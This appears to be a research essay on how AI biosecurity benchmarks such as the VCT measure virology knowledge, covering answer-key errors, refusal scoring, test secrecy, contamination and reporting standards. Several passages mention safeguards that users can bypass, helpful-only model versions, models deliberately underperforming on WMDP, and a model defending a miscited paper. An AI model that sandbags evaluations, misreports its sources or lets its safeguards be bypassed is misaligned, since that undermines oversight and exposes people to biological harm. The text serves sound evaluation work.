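Scores aren't especially low on other tests with hidden questions. Models have scored 65 percent on the HPCT and 68 percent on the WCB, and Astra did better on the unpublished TroubleshootingBench than on questions adapted from published procedures. Contamination may have helped models reach top scores on the older exams sooner, but none of these results shows by how much. Hiding the VCT's questions makes its scores more trustworthy, but it probably has little to do with why they remain below the maximum.

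### Virology missing from the training data

Developers can remove selected biology from a model's training text to guard against misuse. A model trained on little virology would do badly on a virology test. An experiment in which Li and colleagues removed knowledge from a trained model suggests that a crude filter on training text would remove ordinary virology too.

Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and some kinds of personal information from Beam's training data. It says it will add filters for specific harms in future, so Beam seems to have had no special filter for virology. Beam scored 52 percent on the VCT's text questions, in the same range as the leading closed models on the full test. A lack of virology in the training data is therefore unlikely to explain why Beam missed nearly half the questions.

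Less is known about the closed models. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's data to reduce personal information, and Anthropic says it removed duplicates and classified content for Opus 5. Neither description mentions virology, but both are too brief to rule out a filter for it.

GPT-5.5's scores make a strong filter unlikely for that model. A developer who wanted to remove dangerous virology would start with the influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses in the HPCT, yet GPT-5.5 did better on that test than on general virology or molecular biology. A filter could have missed its target, or GPT-5.5 could have scored even higher without one. But there is no evidence that filtering holds down the scores of current leading models, and the evidence from Beam and the HPCT counts against it.

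### Errors in the answer key

Wrong or disputed answers in the key lower scores more under strict scoring, because a single one makes a candidate who knows the truth lose credit for the whole question.

If the key is wrong on a fraction e of the statements, with errors at random, a question with n statements has a fully correct key with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is also the highest score a perfectly informed candidate could expect.

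| Share of statements with a wrong key | Ceiling if n = 4 | If n = 7 | If n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 2% | 92% | 87% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 60% |
| 7% | 75% | 60% | 48% |

An error rate of 2 percent in the answer key would be respectable for questions at the edge of what specialists know. The VCT has roughly 2,250 statements, seven per question, so 2 percent would be 45 mistakes. If these were scattered at random, they would limit the maximum score to about 87 percent. If they came in pairs, with two in the same question, they would affect about half as many questions, and the limit would be about 93 percent.

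Errors in the answer key also distort the estimate of how much a model knows. A model matches the key on a statement when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is p and the key is wrong on a fraction e of statements, the model matches the key with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Opus 5's score implies that it matches the key on 92.7 percent of statements. If the key is wrong on 2 percent of them, Opus 5's true accuracy is 94.5 percent, and about a quarter of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key.

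The answer key would need a much higher error rate to cap scores near their current level. On a test with seven statements per question, the key would have to be wrong on about 7 percent of statements to cap scores at 60 percent. The scoring rule somewhat weakens Ho and Berg's argument that SecureBio's review was too careful to leave half the questions unanswerable, because reviewers could get 93 percent of the statements right and still leave flaws in four out of ten questions. An error rate of 7 percent is not absurd if it includes statements on which good virologists would disagree, such as whether a cause is "likely" or a next step "useful".

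Still, two results give reason to doubt that the ceiling is so low. The best score kept rising after seeming to level off just under 50 percent. GPT-5.5 also reached 64.7 percent on the HPCT, whose questions specialists wrote and checked in much the same way. If the two answer keys are similarly good, the VCT's ceiling should be at least that high, and probably much higher, because GPT-5.5 is surely not perfect at virology.

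SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the VCT, so no person has shown that a score of 80 or 90 percent is possible. By the estimate with seven statements, the experts disagreed with the key on about 19 percent of statements. Some of those disagreements must reflect a lack of time or knowledge, but in others the expert may have been right. The ceiling is almost certainly somewhat below 100 percent. It could be near 60 percent, but no direct evidence supports a ceiling that low.

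### How to tell the explanations apart

The easiest test would be for SecureBio and the developers to take the answers they already have, group the questions by number of statements, and plot the scores. If independent errors on individual statements explain the shortfall under the strict rule, a model that is right about 92 percent of statements should score about 72 percent on questions with four statements and 43 percent on those with ten. That difference should be visible even though there may be only about 50 questions of each length. If scores barely changed with the number of statements, the model would mostly be misunderstanding whole situations, and a more lenient scoring rule would raise its score less.

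They could also give one model exactly the same questions in two formats, which the comparison of o3's scores did not quite do. Doing this, and repeating it with the MBCT, would measure the effect of the format and show whether virology still lags once that effect is removed.

To test whether difficulty reading images lowers scores, a virologist could describe each picture in words, and the model could answer once with the picture and once with the description. The description would have to report what is visible without interpreting it, which is difficult. If scores were only slightly higher with the descriptions, difficulty reading images would not be the main cause of the model's errors.

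To test the role of unwritten knowledge, reviewers could mark whether a published source settles each statement. Evaluators could then compare a model's accuracy on the two groups of statements within the same test. This would be much better than comparing ProtocolQA with TroubleshootingBench, because the scoring, authors and general subject would stay the same.

Correcting errors in the answer key would require a new panel of virologists. Rechecking all 322 questions would be expensive, but the panel could start with those on which leading models from different developers give the same answer and it differs from the key. A question with seven statements has 128 possible answer sets, so two models would rarely choose the same wrong one by chance, though they might share a misconception from similar training data. The panel should therefore see both answers without knowing which is official,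 and have enough time to consult colleagues and the literature.

The effect of missing training data is the hardest to isolate. A developer would have to train two models that differed only in whether their data included virology, then compare how much lower each scored on the VCT than on the MBCT. This is affordable with small models, but they may score too low on the VCT for the difference to show.

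The panel would probably be the most useful of these experiments for anyone who relies on the VCT to compare models. If the panel put the ceiling at 90 percent, the test could separate better models from worse ones for some time, but Opus 5 would already be within a few points of a 65 percent ceiling.

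## How refusals distort the scores

A model can also lose points on questions it doesn't answer. Developers train their models to decline requests that could help someone cause harm. Many also run separate filter programs that block risky questions or answers, regardless of what the model would have done. If a test counts every declined question as wrong, a model that could answer correctly but declines gets the same score as one that couldn't.

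Counting refusals as wrong answers would be fair in a test of usefulness, since an assistant that won't answer doesn't help the person asking, but a safety test has to allow for people who get around the safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns that testing with safeguards switched on can create misplaced confidence, because moderately skilled people can bypass many of them. A low score caused by refusals is evidence that the safeguards work on questions like those in the test, but not that the model lacks the knowledge.

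### Why virology draws more refusals

Safeguards against biological misuse have to be strictest around dangerous pathogens, where legitimate and harmful questions look much alike. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* gives the example of a live vaccine, which a developer can make only by growing the pathogen. If a filter's only input is a question about growing a virus, it can't distinguish a vaccine developer from an attacker, so it has to block both or allow both.

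Claude Opus 4 and Astra both refused more questions as the subject got more sensitive, so their scores measure their ability least well on the most dangerous topics. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, declined over half of the molecular biology test (MBCT) but over 90 percent of the human pathogen test (HPCT). On OpenAI's tests, Astra declined about 4 percent of ProtocolQA, which covers common laboratory procedures, and 7 percent of the VCT, which leaves out overtly hazardous material. It declined 27 percent of OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, which covers every stage of making a biological threat.

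Refusals also distort scores on general biology tests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all biology queries and could pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, found that about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index were rerouted this way, mostly science questions from tests such as GPQA. An update in August cut the rerouting of harmless biology queries by roughly 85 percent, according to Forkast, but virology queries still went to a less capable model. The update should have made general biology scores more reliable, but virology scores still need to be corrected.

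### Three ways to count a refusal

Suppose a test has N questions, of which a model answers R correctly and declines D. An evaluator can count the refusals in three ways:

- as wrong, which gives a score of R / N
- as right, which gives (R + D) / N
- not at all, which gives R / (N − D)

On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, got six wrong and declined 16. Its score is 38/60, or 63.3 percent, if refusals count as wrong, and 54/60, or 90.0 percent, if they count as right. Leaving them out gives 38/44, or about 86 percent. OpenAI's warning line is 80 percent, so Astra is below it only if refusals count as wrong.

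Counting refusals as wrong gives a lower bound on what the model would have scored without refusing, and counting them as right gives an upper bound. Leaving them out gives an estimate that assumes the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the rest.

A rough estimate is enough here. To reach 80 percent, Astra needed 48 correct answers, including 10 of the 16 questions it declined. Guessing among four options would yield about four of those, and Astra's accuracy on the other questions would yield about 14. Unless the declined questions were much harder, Astra would probably have reached 80 percent if it had answered them. This isn't certain, because a score based on 44 questions has a margin of error of about ten points.

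The same arithmetic works for OpenAI's other three tests of laboratory knowledge.

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |

The method changes the result only on the tacit-knowledge test. On the other three tests, the lower and upper bounds are on the same side of the warning line.

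OpenAI uses the upper bound when it checks whether a model has passed a threshold. This is cautious, because a dangerous model can't appear safe just by declining questions. But the upper bound is a poor way to compare models, because it rises each time a model declines a question it would have got wrong, and a model that declined all 60 questions would score 100 percent.

On TroubleshootingBench, Astra scores 48.4 percent with refusals counted as wrong, and its upper bound is 63.5 percent. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives that model 48.0 percent. Comparing Sol's score with Astra's upper bound can therefore mislead, because it suggests an improvement of more than 15 points. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater capability.

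Mixing the methods causes a different error. A chart in the GPT-5.6 card shows an older model, GPT-5.4, with a low score on the tacit-knowledge test because OpenAI plotted it without a correction for refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent with refusals counted as wrong, which is below the warning line, and 83.8 percent with them counted as right, which is above it. Leaving refusals out gives 80.0 percent by the formula above, exactly on the line.

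OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" scores count refusals as correct, whereas SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores exclude them. On the VCT, Astra has a refusal-adjusted score of 63.1 percent and a refusal-corrected score of 57.8 percent. The method of counting explains only part of this gap, because SecureBio also tested a pre-release version. Still, anyone who took the two terms to mean the same thing would wrongly conclude that the evaluators disagreed by five points about how much virology Astra knows.

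### How leaving refusals out can flatter a model

Refusal rates vary widely between models. GPT-5.4 declined 35 percent of the HPCT, while GPT-5.5 declined almost none of it. However, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's content filters off, whereas its figures for GPT-5.4 on at least one other test included refusals by the filters. The lower refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI had made the newer model more permissive for the public.

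If SecureBio excludes refusals, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both score higher than GPT-5.5's 64.7 percent on the HPCT. The comparison means very little for Opus 4, because its score is based on about ten or fewer of the 100 questions. At ten questions, the margin of error is about 30 points in either direction. Repeating the test doesn't reduce that margin much if the model answers the same few questions each time.

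Even with a large sample, the questions a model answers may not be typical of the test. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time on a test's 50 easy questions and 40 percent of the time on its 50 hard ones. If it answered everything, it would score 60 percent. If it declined 40 of the hard questions, it would get 44 of the remaining 60 right and score 73 percent, although it knew no more.

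The bias can also go the other way. A model that declined 40 of the easy questions would score 47 percent. Which case is more realistic depends on why models decline. A model may well detect danger most readily in subjects where it would answer most accurately, and leaving refusals out would then understate its knowledge. But the most hazardous questions may also be the most specialised, in which case leaving refusals out would overstate the model's knowledge.

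How refusals are counted can reverse a ranking, as it does on World Class Biology (WCB), SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge. GPT-5.4 scores 57.2 percent after correction for refusals, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 53.2 percent. GPT-5.4 declined about 16 percent of the questions, while GPT-5.5 declined only 4.9 percent. If refusals were counted as wrong answers, GPT-5.4 would drop to about 48 percent and GPT-5.5 would stay above 50 percent.

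SecureBio partly addresses the problem by marking models with high refusal rates in its charts. A model that declines more than a quarter of a test's questions appears as a faint point, and on the HPCT a model that declines more than 90 percent also gets a warning sign. It would be better to compare two models only on the questions both answered, so that neither gains an advantage by skipping hard ones. However, almost no questions would remain if one of the models were Opus 4.

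Rankings on general tests have the same weakness. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the company, which also compares models, had Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. This mainly affected one coding test and three general exams, including GPQA. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* found that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself and stayed at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the rest. Its ranking dropped significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures. The combined score is a reasonable guide for customers, who would get the same two models, but it doesn't measure Fable 5's own knowledge.

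A model's refusal rate can also vary with the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on a data-analysis test using two different harnesses. The model refused 49.3 percent of the time with one and 16.8 percent with the other. Claude Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern on all the tests unrelated to biosecurity, refusing more often with the harness that had produced fewer refusals from Fable 5.1. These are one company's own results, but a difference of that size means that two evaluators could report very different refusal rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

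### Refusals that contain part of the answer

All three methods assume that a model either answers a question or declines it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes did both. In one task on DNA synthesis screening, it declined fully or partly in 23 percent of attempts, even with the external filters off, but still typically submitted a partly correct answer.

The same thing happened in a series of protein-design tasks. GPT-5.5 often declined the stated goal and offered a less worrying alternative, then did work that met some of the original requirements. In one reply, it declined to recommend a tool for the requested purpose and then listed several that would have counted as correct answers. On another task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned points.

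SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores for these tasks exclude every run with a stated refusal, even if the rest of the response earned points. This keeps the method consistent but discards evidence of what the model revealed. Scoring these runs as zero would be worse, because responses that gave some help would be counted as giving none.

OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. They combine outright refusals with "safe completions", which are responses that leave out risky details and don't fully answer the question. Some of Astra's 16 refusals on the tacit-knowledge test may therefore contain useful information. A safety test would be more informative if evaluators graded the content of each response and separately recorded whether it included a refusal.

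### Testing without the safeguards

The most direct remedy is to remove the safeguards during testing, so that models refuse less often. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three kinds of access that OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5: the normal service with filters, the model without filters, and a helpful-only version with neither filters nor training to refuse. SecureBio states in *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* that it requests models without either safeguard and discloses which versions it received.

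Switching off the filters is the simpler step, since it leaves the model unchanged. It works best when the filters cause most of the refusals. LatchBio found that most refusals on biosecurity tests came almost instantly, which suggests a filter blocked the question before the model started work. On its other tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis.

But turning off the filters does not remove the model's own training to refuse. With the filters off, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to launch still declined the highest-level planning steps in SecureBio's protein-design tasks. SecureBio reports that this version also refused outright a task on DNA synthesis screening, and that the helpful-only version then set a new record on the same task. A test with only the filters off would have recorded no success on a task where the underlying model was the best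 SecureBio had tested.

Helpful-only versions avoid this problem, but the additional training that removes refusals may also make a model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues point to an earlier OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, and they therefore recommend testing both versions. Astra's release model did better than its helpful-only version at predicting the effects of changes to a human protein, scoring 0.40 against 0.35. The helpful-only version did slightly better on another prediction task, about how coronaviruses enter cells, scoring 0.45 against 0.42.

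Evaluators also need to test both the helpful-only and released versions, because a helpful-only score estimates what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards, while the released version's score shows what an ordinary user can get. Anthropic included helpful-only versions in its own tests of Claude Opus 4, so refusals obscured the model's abilities less for Anthropic than for SecureBio, which had difficulty scoring them.

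OpenAI reports helpful-only results for its tests of expert-level biological design, but for its four tests of laboratory knowledge it reports the release model's scores with and without the correction. Running the helpful-only version of Astra on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions would give a single score instead of a range of 63 to 90 percent. That score could be slightly too low if the extra training weakened the model, but it would be far more informative than the range.

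Testing a helpful-only version can still understate what a model knows if the developer has tried to remove some of its knowledge. The removal may only have made that knowledge harder to reach, so a determined attacker might recover it even though the model answered every test question as well as it could. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to say whether they tried to defeat such safeguards during testing and how hard they tried. A model that doesn't refuse may also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI found this hard to detect when it instructed its models to do so on WMDP.

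## Who may see the questions and what outsiders can check

Outsiders can't check a published VCT score by reading the questions, because SecureBio doesn't release them to the public. Letting more people read a test makes it more likely that someone will find its mistakes, but also that future models will learn the answers. Evaluators have handled this trade-off differently for different tests.

### Four levels of access

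Most of the questions in the most open tests, such as WMDP and LAB-Bench, are public, so anyone can read them, dispute an answer or try them on a new model. But FutureHouse kept about a fifth of LAB-Bench's questions private to monitor contamination, and the public version of WMDP leaves out the 122 sensitive biology questions. Researchers who want WMDP's biology papers for unlearning experiments must apply using *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, a form from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio. They agree to share the papers only with collaborators they have listed, unless they get permission.

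The VCT is less open. SecureBio shares it with developers under certain conditions, and they can run it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, so they must have the answer key as well as the questions, since they couldn't score their models without it.

Some tests are available only to the organisation that runs them. OpenAI has not published its 60-question test of tacit knowledge, and Anthropic used a private 33-question test about biological weapons for Claude Opus 4. SecureBio also keeps separate groups of tasks for its evaluations, called holdout sets, that it shares with nobody.

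Governments disclose the least. According to Ho and Berg, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from major developers in May 2024 and published the results without naming the models. Readers could not see the questions either. Government tests may still resemble ones that companies know, because SecureBio has a research contract with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, and a share in a contract to supply biology evaluations to the European Union's AI Office.

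The human pathogen test (HPCT) and World Class Biology (WCB) are more restricted than the VCT but less restricted than tests that only their owners run. SecureBio calls both non-public, and when it runs a non-public test for a company, it doesn't give the company the solutions. But Reflection scored models on both tests itself, so it must have had the answers or the grading rubrics. Access seems to depend on the arrangement with each company.

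| Test | Who can see the questions | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | anyone, apart from the 122 withheld | anyone |
| LAB-Bench | anyone, apart from about a fifth kept private | anyone |
| VCT | safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field | SecureBio and developers |
| HPCT and WCB | SecureBio and some partners | SecureBio and at least one developer |
| SecureBio's holdout sets | SecureBio | SecureBio |
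| Government tests | the agency and its contractors | the agency |

People outside these groups have also seen some of the questions. In their study of how much models help novices, Zhang and colleagues gave questions from the VCT, HPCT and WCB to ten people without a science background. The researchers used code names for the tests to make cheating harder, and those who collected the data did not have the answers.

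### How developers get the VCT

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which the major developers share the VCT, also supported its creation. According to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*, this support came through its work with the AI Safety Fund, and the questions are now available to safety teams, regulators and academics working on AI and biological safety. The companies whose models are tested therefore belong to the body that supported the test, and they can get a copy of it.

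The Forum's announcement gives no conditions of use. SecureBio has a general rule that companies may not train on any part of its evaluations, and it reserves the right to refuse a test if the protections against harmful use are inadequate. It also licenses evaluations to several leading developers. It is unclear whether a Forum member needs a separate licence for the VCT, or what would happen to a company that broke the training rule.

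The Forum has broader guidelines for deciding what to disclose. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information into three tiers:

- The public gets the general method, the main findings, the study's limitations and one example question, with any hazardous details blacked out.
- Trusted networks of researchers, developers and government agencies also get detailed methods, full threat scenarios and a closer analysis of the results.
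- Private datasets, training data and specific weaknesses in a model go only to those who need them for a decision, such as the developer or a national security agency.

A footnote allows evaluators to share private datasets through trusted networks such as the Forum. The VCT has a similar arrangement, which gives more people access than the third tier would normally allow.

The tiers can also change with the result. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives outsiders the least information about the riskiest models. This limit on disclosure also applies to more models than it did in early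 2025, now that the leading ones have passed the expert level on the VCT.

### Two reasons for secrecy

Evaluators keep questions secret for two reasons. The first is information hazard, the risk that true information will cause harm if it spreads. A question about a dangerous pathogen could teach a reader something harmful, especially with the answer attached. The second is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data and make its score a poor guide to how it would do on new questions.

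The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to vet anyone who receives hazardous questions and to tell the public how they created and validated the set, perhaps with invented examples. It also advises them to limit contamination by withholding a large part of the set, even when nothing in it is dangerous. If they withhold only a small part, a developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those.

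A measure that works against one problem may do nothing about the other.

| Measure | Effect on information hazard | Effect on contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Blacking out a pathogen's name | reduces it | almost none |
| Sharing only with vetted developers | reduces it | leaves the developers able to train on the questions |
| Replacing old questions with new ones | none | reduces it |
| Adding a canary string | none | makes it easier to prevent and detect |

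A canary string is a unique run of characters that evaluators put in their test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on one of those files. The method fails if someone copies the questions without the string, or if a developer doesn't look for it.

Contamination stops mattering once evaluators retire a test, but publishing hazardous answers is still dangerous. If OpenAI retires TroubleshootingBench, for example, it could publish the questions and let outsiders check its answer key, provided the questions are harmless and the scientists who supplied the procedures agree.

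SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of the VCT, so contamination is probably a stronger reason than misuse for keeping most of its questions secret. Both reasons apply to the HPCT because of the pathogens it covers. WMDP's indirect questions were safe enough to publish, but publishing them left the test open to contamination.

To detect contamination, SecureBio regularly compares each model's score on the holdout set with its score on the questions that others have seen. Suppose a model would score s on new questions but has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the shared ones. Its score on the shared set would be

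c + (1 − c) × s

If a model that would score 50 percent without memorising any answers has memorised a fifth of the shared ones, it would score 60 percent on the shared set and still about 50 percent on the holdout set.

The ten-point gap could go unnoticed if the holdout set is small. With a hypothetical 60 questions in the holdout set and 322 in the shared set, chance differences between the questions could produce a gap of about 14 points, so a model would have to memorise more than a quarter of the shared answers before the gap stood out. SecureBio can improve the comparison by checking whether other models show the same gap, which would suggest that one set is harder. Even then, a modest holdout set will catch only fairly serious contamination.

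SecureBio also gives companies only overall scores, so that they can't identify particular questions and train their models to answer them. But this also means developers can't see which questions their models got wrong when SecureBio runs the test, so they can't tell SecureBio about apparent mistakes in the answer key.

### When participants found the questions online

Publishing a test can spoil it for people as well as for models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found the full text of questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects, online. The researchers stopped collecting answers for Humanity's Last Exam early and collected more for the other tests. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers.

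The researchers were confident that participants complied, but nobody could confirm it. Most participants were staff who worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat. The study compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Because anyone who found an answer online wouldn't need a model, published answers could help the internet-only group more and make models look less helpful than they are.

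The same problem would affect any new expert baseline for the VCT. SecureBio's virologists could search the web while they worked, but future virologists couldn't do so under the same conditions if the questions were online. A ban on training wouldn't stop models with search tools from looking up the answers during the test. Evaluators who use a public test have to block the relevant websites or remove the search tools, whereas with a private test they can leave the web open.

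### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

An outside evaluator can test a developer's model on secret questions before release and publish its findings. SecureBio did this with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

In all such work, SecureBio chooses its own methods and never accepts funding that depends on the result. It sometimes charges companies for the cost of a test, and it discloses in its public reports whether it was paid. These rules build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators.

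OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block risky biology questions, but the models still had their refusal training.

The team ran its four knowledge tests on the newer version at a very high reasoning setting. It repeated each test at least ten times and compared the results with those of other models and human experts. It also used BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that experts had divided into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. Because OpenAI's filters were off, this test couldn't measure how often the public version would refuse. The team also had the model carry out computer-based biological tasks with software tools.

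Three SecureBio scientists then questioned both versions for about 22 hours in total, roughly seven hours per scientist. All had PhDs, and together they had 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. They wanted to find out how readily the models would answer high-risk questions and how much dual-use knowledge the models had.

In conversations with the models, the experts found problems that the knowledge tests could not reveal. The newer version sometimes cited a paper that did not support its claims, and it defended one such mistake until an expert pointed it out. Responses meant to be safe occasionally still contained dual-use information. But when two of the experts asked about their own fields of virology, the models refused so often that it was difficult to assess the models' knowledge.

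A helpful-only version would have reduced this problem. OpenAI supplied one when SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the experts used it for their conversations.

Before publishing a report, SecureBio sends it to the developer. The developer can ask for the removal of confidential business information, but it has no right to remove poor results. SecureBio also withholds hazardous details, which it identifies using BioTIER's list of prompts that models should refuse, advice from outside experts, or both. If it removes anything, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions.

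SecureBio did not systematically test how hard it is to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards, but it concluded that a highly motivated user might be able to. Three experts had eight days, which is a short time to probe that question on top of everything else. The report gives good evidence of what the pre-release models could do on SecureBio's tests, but weaker evidence of what someone determined to misuse the released model could get from it.

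### A checklist for developers' reports

Most published results still come from developers themselves. STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is meant to make their reports easier to judge. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in 2025 with feedback from 23 experts in government, industry, academia and civil society.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover how a test relates to a threat, how its makers built and scored it, how the evaluators got the best performance out of the model, how the model performed, how people performed, and what the developer concludes. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. No single test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives, such as the criteria for human graders and those for automated graders.

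One criterion distinguishes ruling out a dangerous capability, which means showing that a model lacks it, from ruling it in, which means showing that the model has it. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60 percent. Answering such questions is probably easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, but a higher score would be only slight evidence that it has the skill. For full credit, a developer must give the score ranges, justify them and state whether it set them before running the test.

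Developers get credit only for information in the report itself. A developer that leaves out the experts' score on the VCT loses credit, even though SecureBio has published that score elsewhere. Without this rule, a reader would have to find several papers to learn whether 50 percent is a good result.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could describe a badly designed test in full detail and receive full marks, because STREAM's purpose is to give readers enough information to notice the flaws themselves.

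Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object.

The reports did best on different criteria. For the VCT, only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out the expert score, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave. Together, the best examples of each practice from the three developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, and fully met eight. Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA, and Google no more than five of 19 for any test.

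None of the three reports included an example question, described elicitation in full, or stated what results would have refuted the developer's conclusion. Elicitation means everything evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance, including the prompts they write, the tools they provide and the computing time they allow. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor testing. A developer that never states what results would change its mind can also fit almost any scores to the conclusion it prefers.

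The graded reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. All three graders had helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that other reasonable graders might disagree with some of their judgements. However, it takes little judgement to see that a report has no example question.

### Reports from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a STREAM assessment of a 2026 report, so there is no direct comparison. Individual reports show some progress. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear risk thresholds for individual tests. OpenAI's card for Astra now gives a warning line for each of its four tests of laboratory knowledge, and it reports scores both with refusals counted as right and with refusals counted as wrong.

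Reporting has also spread to more companies. Ho and Berg found no information about biological risk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. By February 2026, SecureBio listed xAI among the companies that had cited its tests in model reports or risk frameworks.

Warning lines are a step towards specifying which results would refute a conclusion, but they don't show how to interpret a mixed result. Astra, for example, scores above the line on the VCT and below it on ProtocolQA. A developer would have to state in advance which combination of results would change its conclusion. On elicitation, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the model had search tools on the VCT and that the score was the best of several versions. This is useful, but less than the full account STREAM requires.

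*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme, would also require developers to disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether any evaluations went unpublished because of legal or strategic constraints. Without these disclosures, a developer could mislead readers by publishing only its reassuring tests, even if it described each one accurately.

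The scheme also covers cryptographic commitments, which let a developer prove later that it made a decision in advance, without revealing the decision at the time. The developer writes down its warning lines and what each pattern of results would mean, then runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different string. The developer publishes the string before running the tests. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the string and confirm that nobody changed the warning lines.

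The file also needs some random characters, or outsiders could guess the text and check their guesses against the string. A developer could still make several commitments and reveal only the convenient one, unless the auditor knows about all of them. The method can show when a developer wrote something down, but not whether the warning lines were sensible.

### Developers marking their own work

Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objects that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports the remark from a talk about AI testing in general. The objection is particularly strong in biology, where companies have a legitimate reason to keep their questions private. Ho and Berg add that developers could gain from testing or reporting too little, since a worrying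 result may require them to add safeguards that slow them down.

They accept that some secrecy is necessary but doubt that information hazards explain all of it. Their main example is a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that, or 125 percent. Nobody could reach that threshold if scores stopped at 100. Anthropic's report didn't give the maximum score, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold could be crossed.

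This criticism is convincing because the missing number, the grading rubric's maximum score, would not have helped anyone build a weapon, although publishing the rubric itself might be hazardous. Other details that Ho and Berg list as missing, such as who carried out a company's adversarial testing, would not have helped either.

Developers can still publish example questions with the dangerous parts removed. Reed and colleagues recommend this for private tests, including Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons, where readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question that hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the task's structure and its difficulty relative to the rest of the test. A single example would add little risk of contamination.

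A redacted example shows readers what kind of task the model faced, but they can't check whether the answer is correct, because the answer is usually the part that needs hiding. The developer also chooses the example, so readers have to trust that it is typical. Even a random example would reveal little about the quality of the whole set. If one question in ten were flawed, an outside expert would have to check 22 random questions to have a 90 percent chance of finding a flawed one.

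For checks like that, McCaslin and colleagues propose third-party attestation. The developer gives the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which makes a statement about them in the developer's report. Virologists working for such a body could check a random sample of questions, read the full prompts and compare the grading rubric with the scores without publishing anything hazardous.

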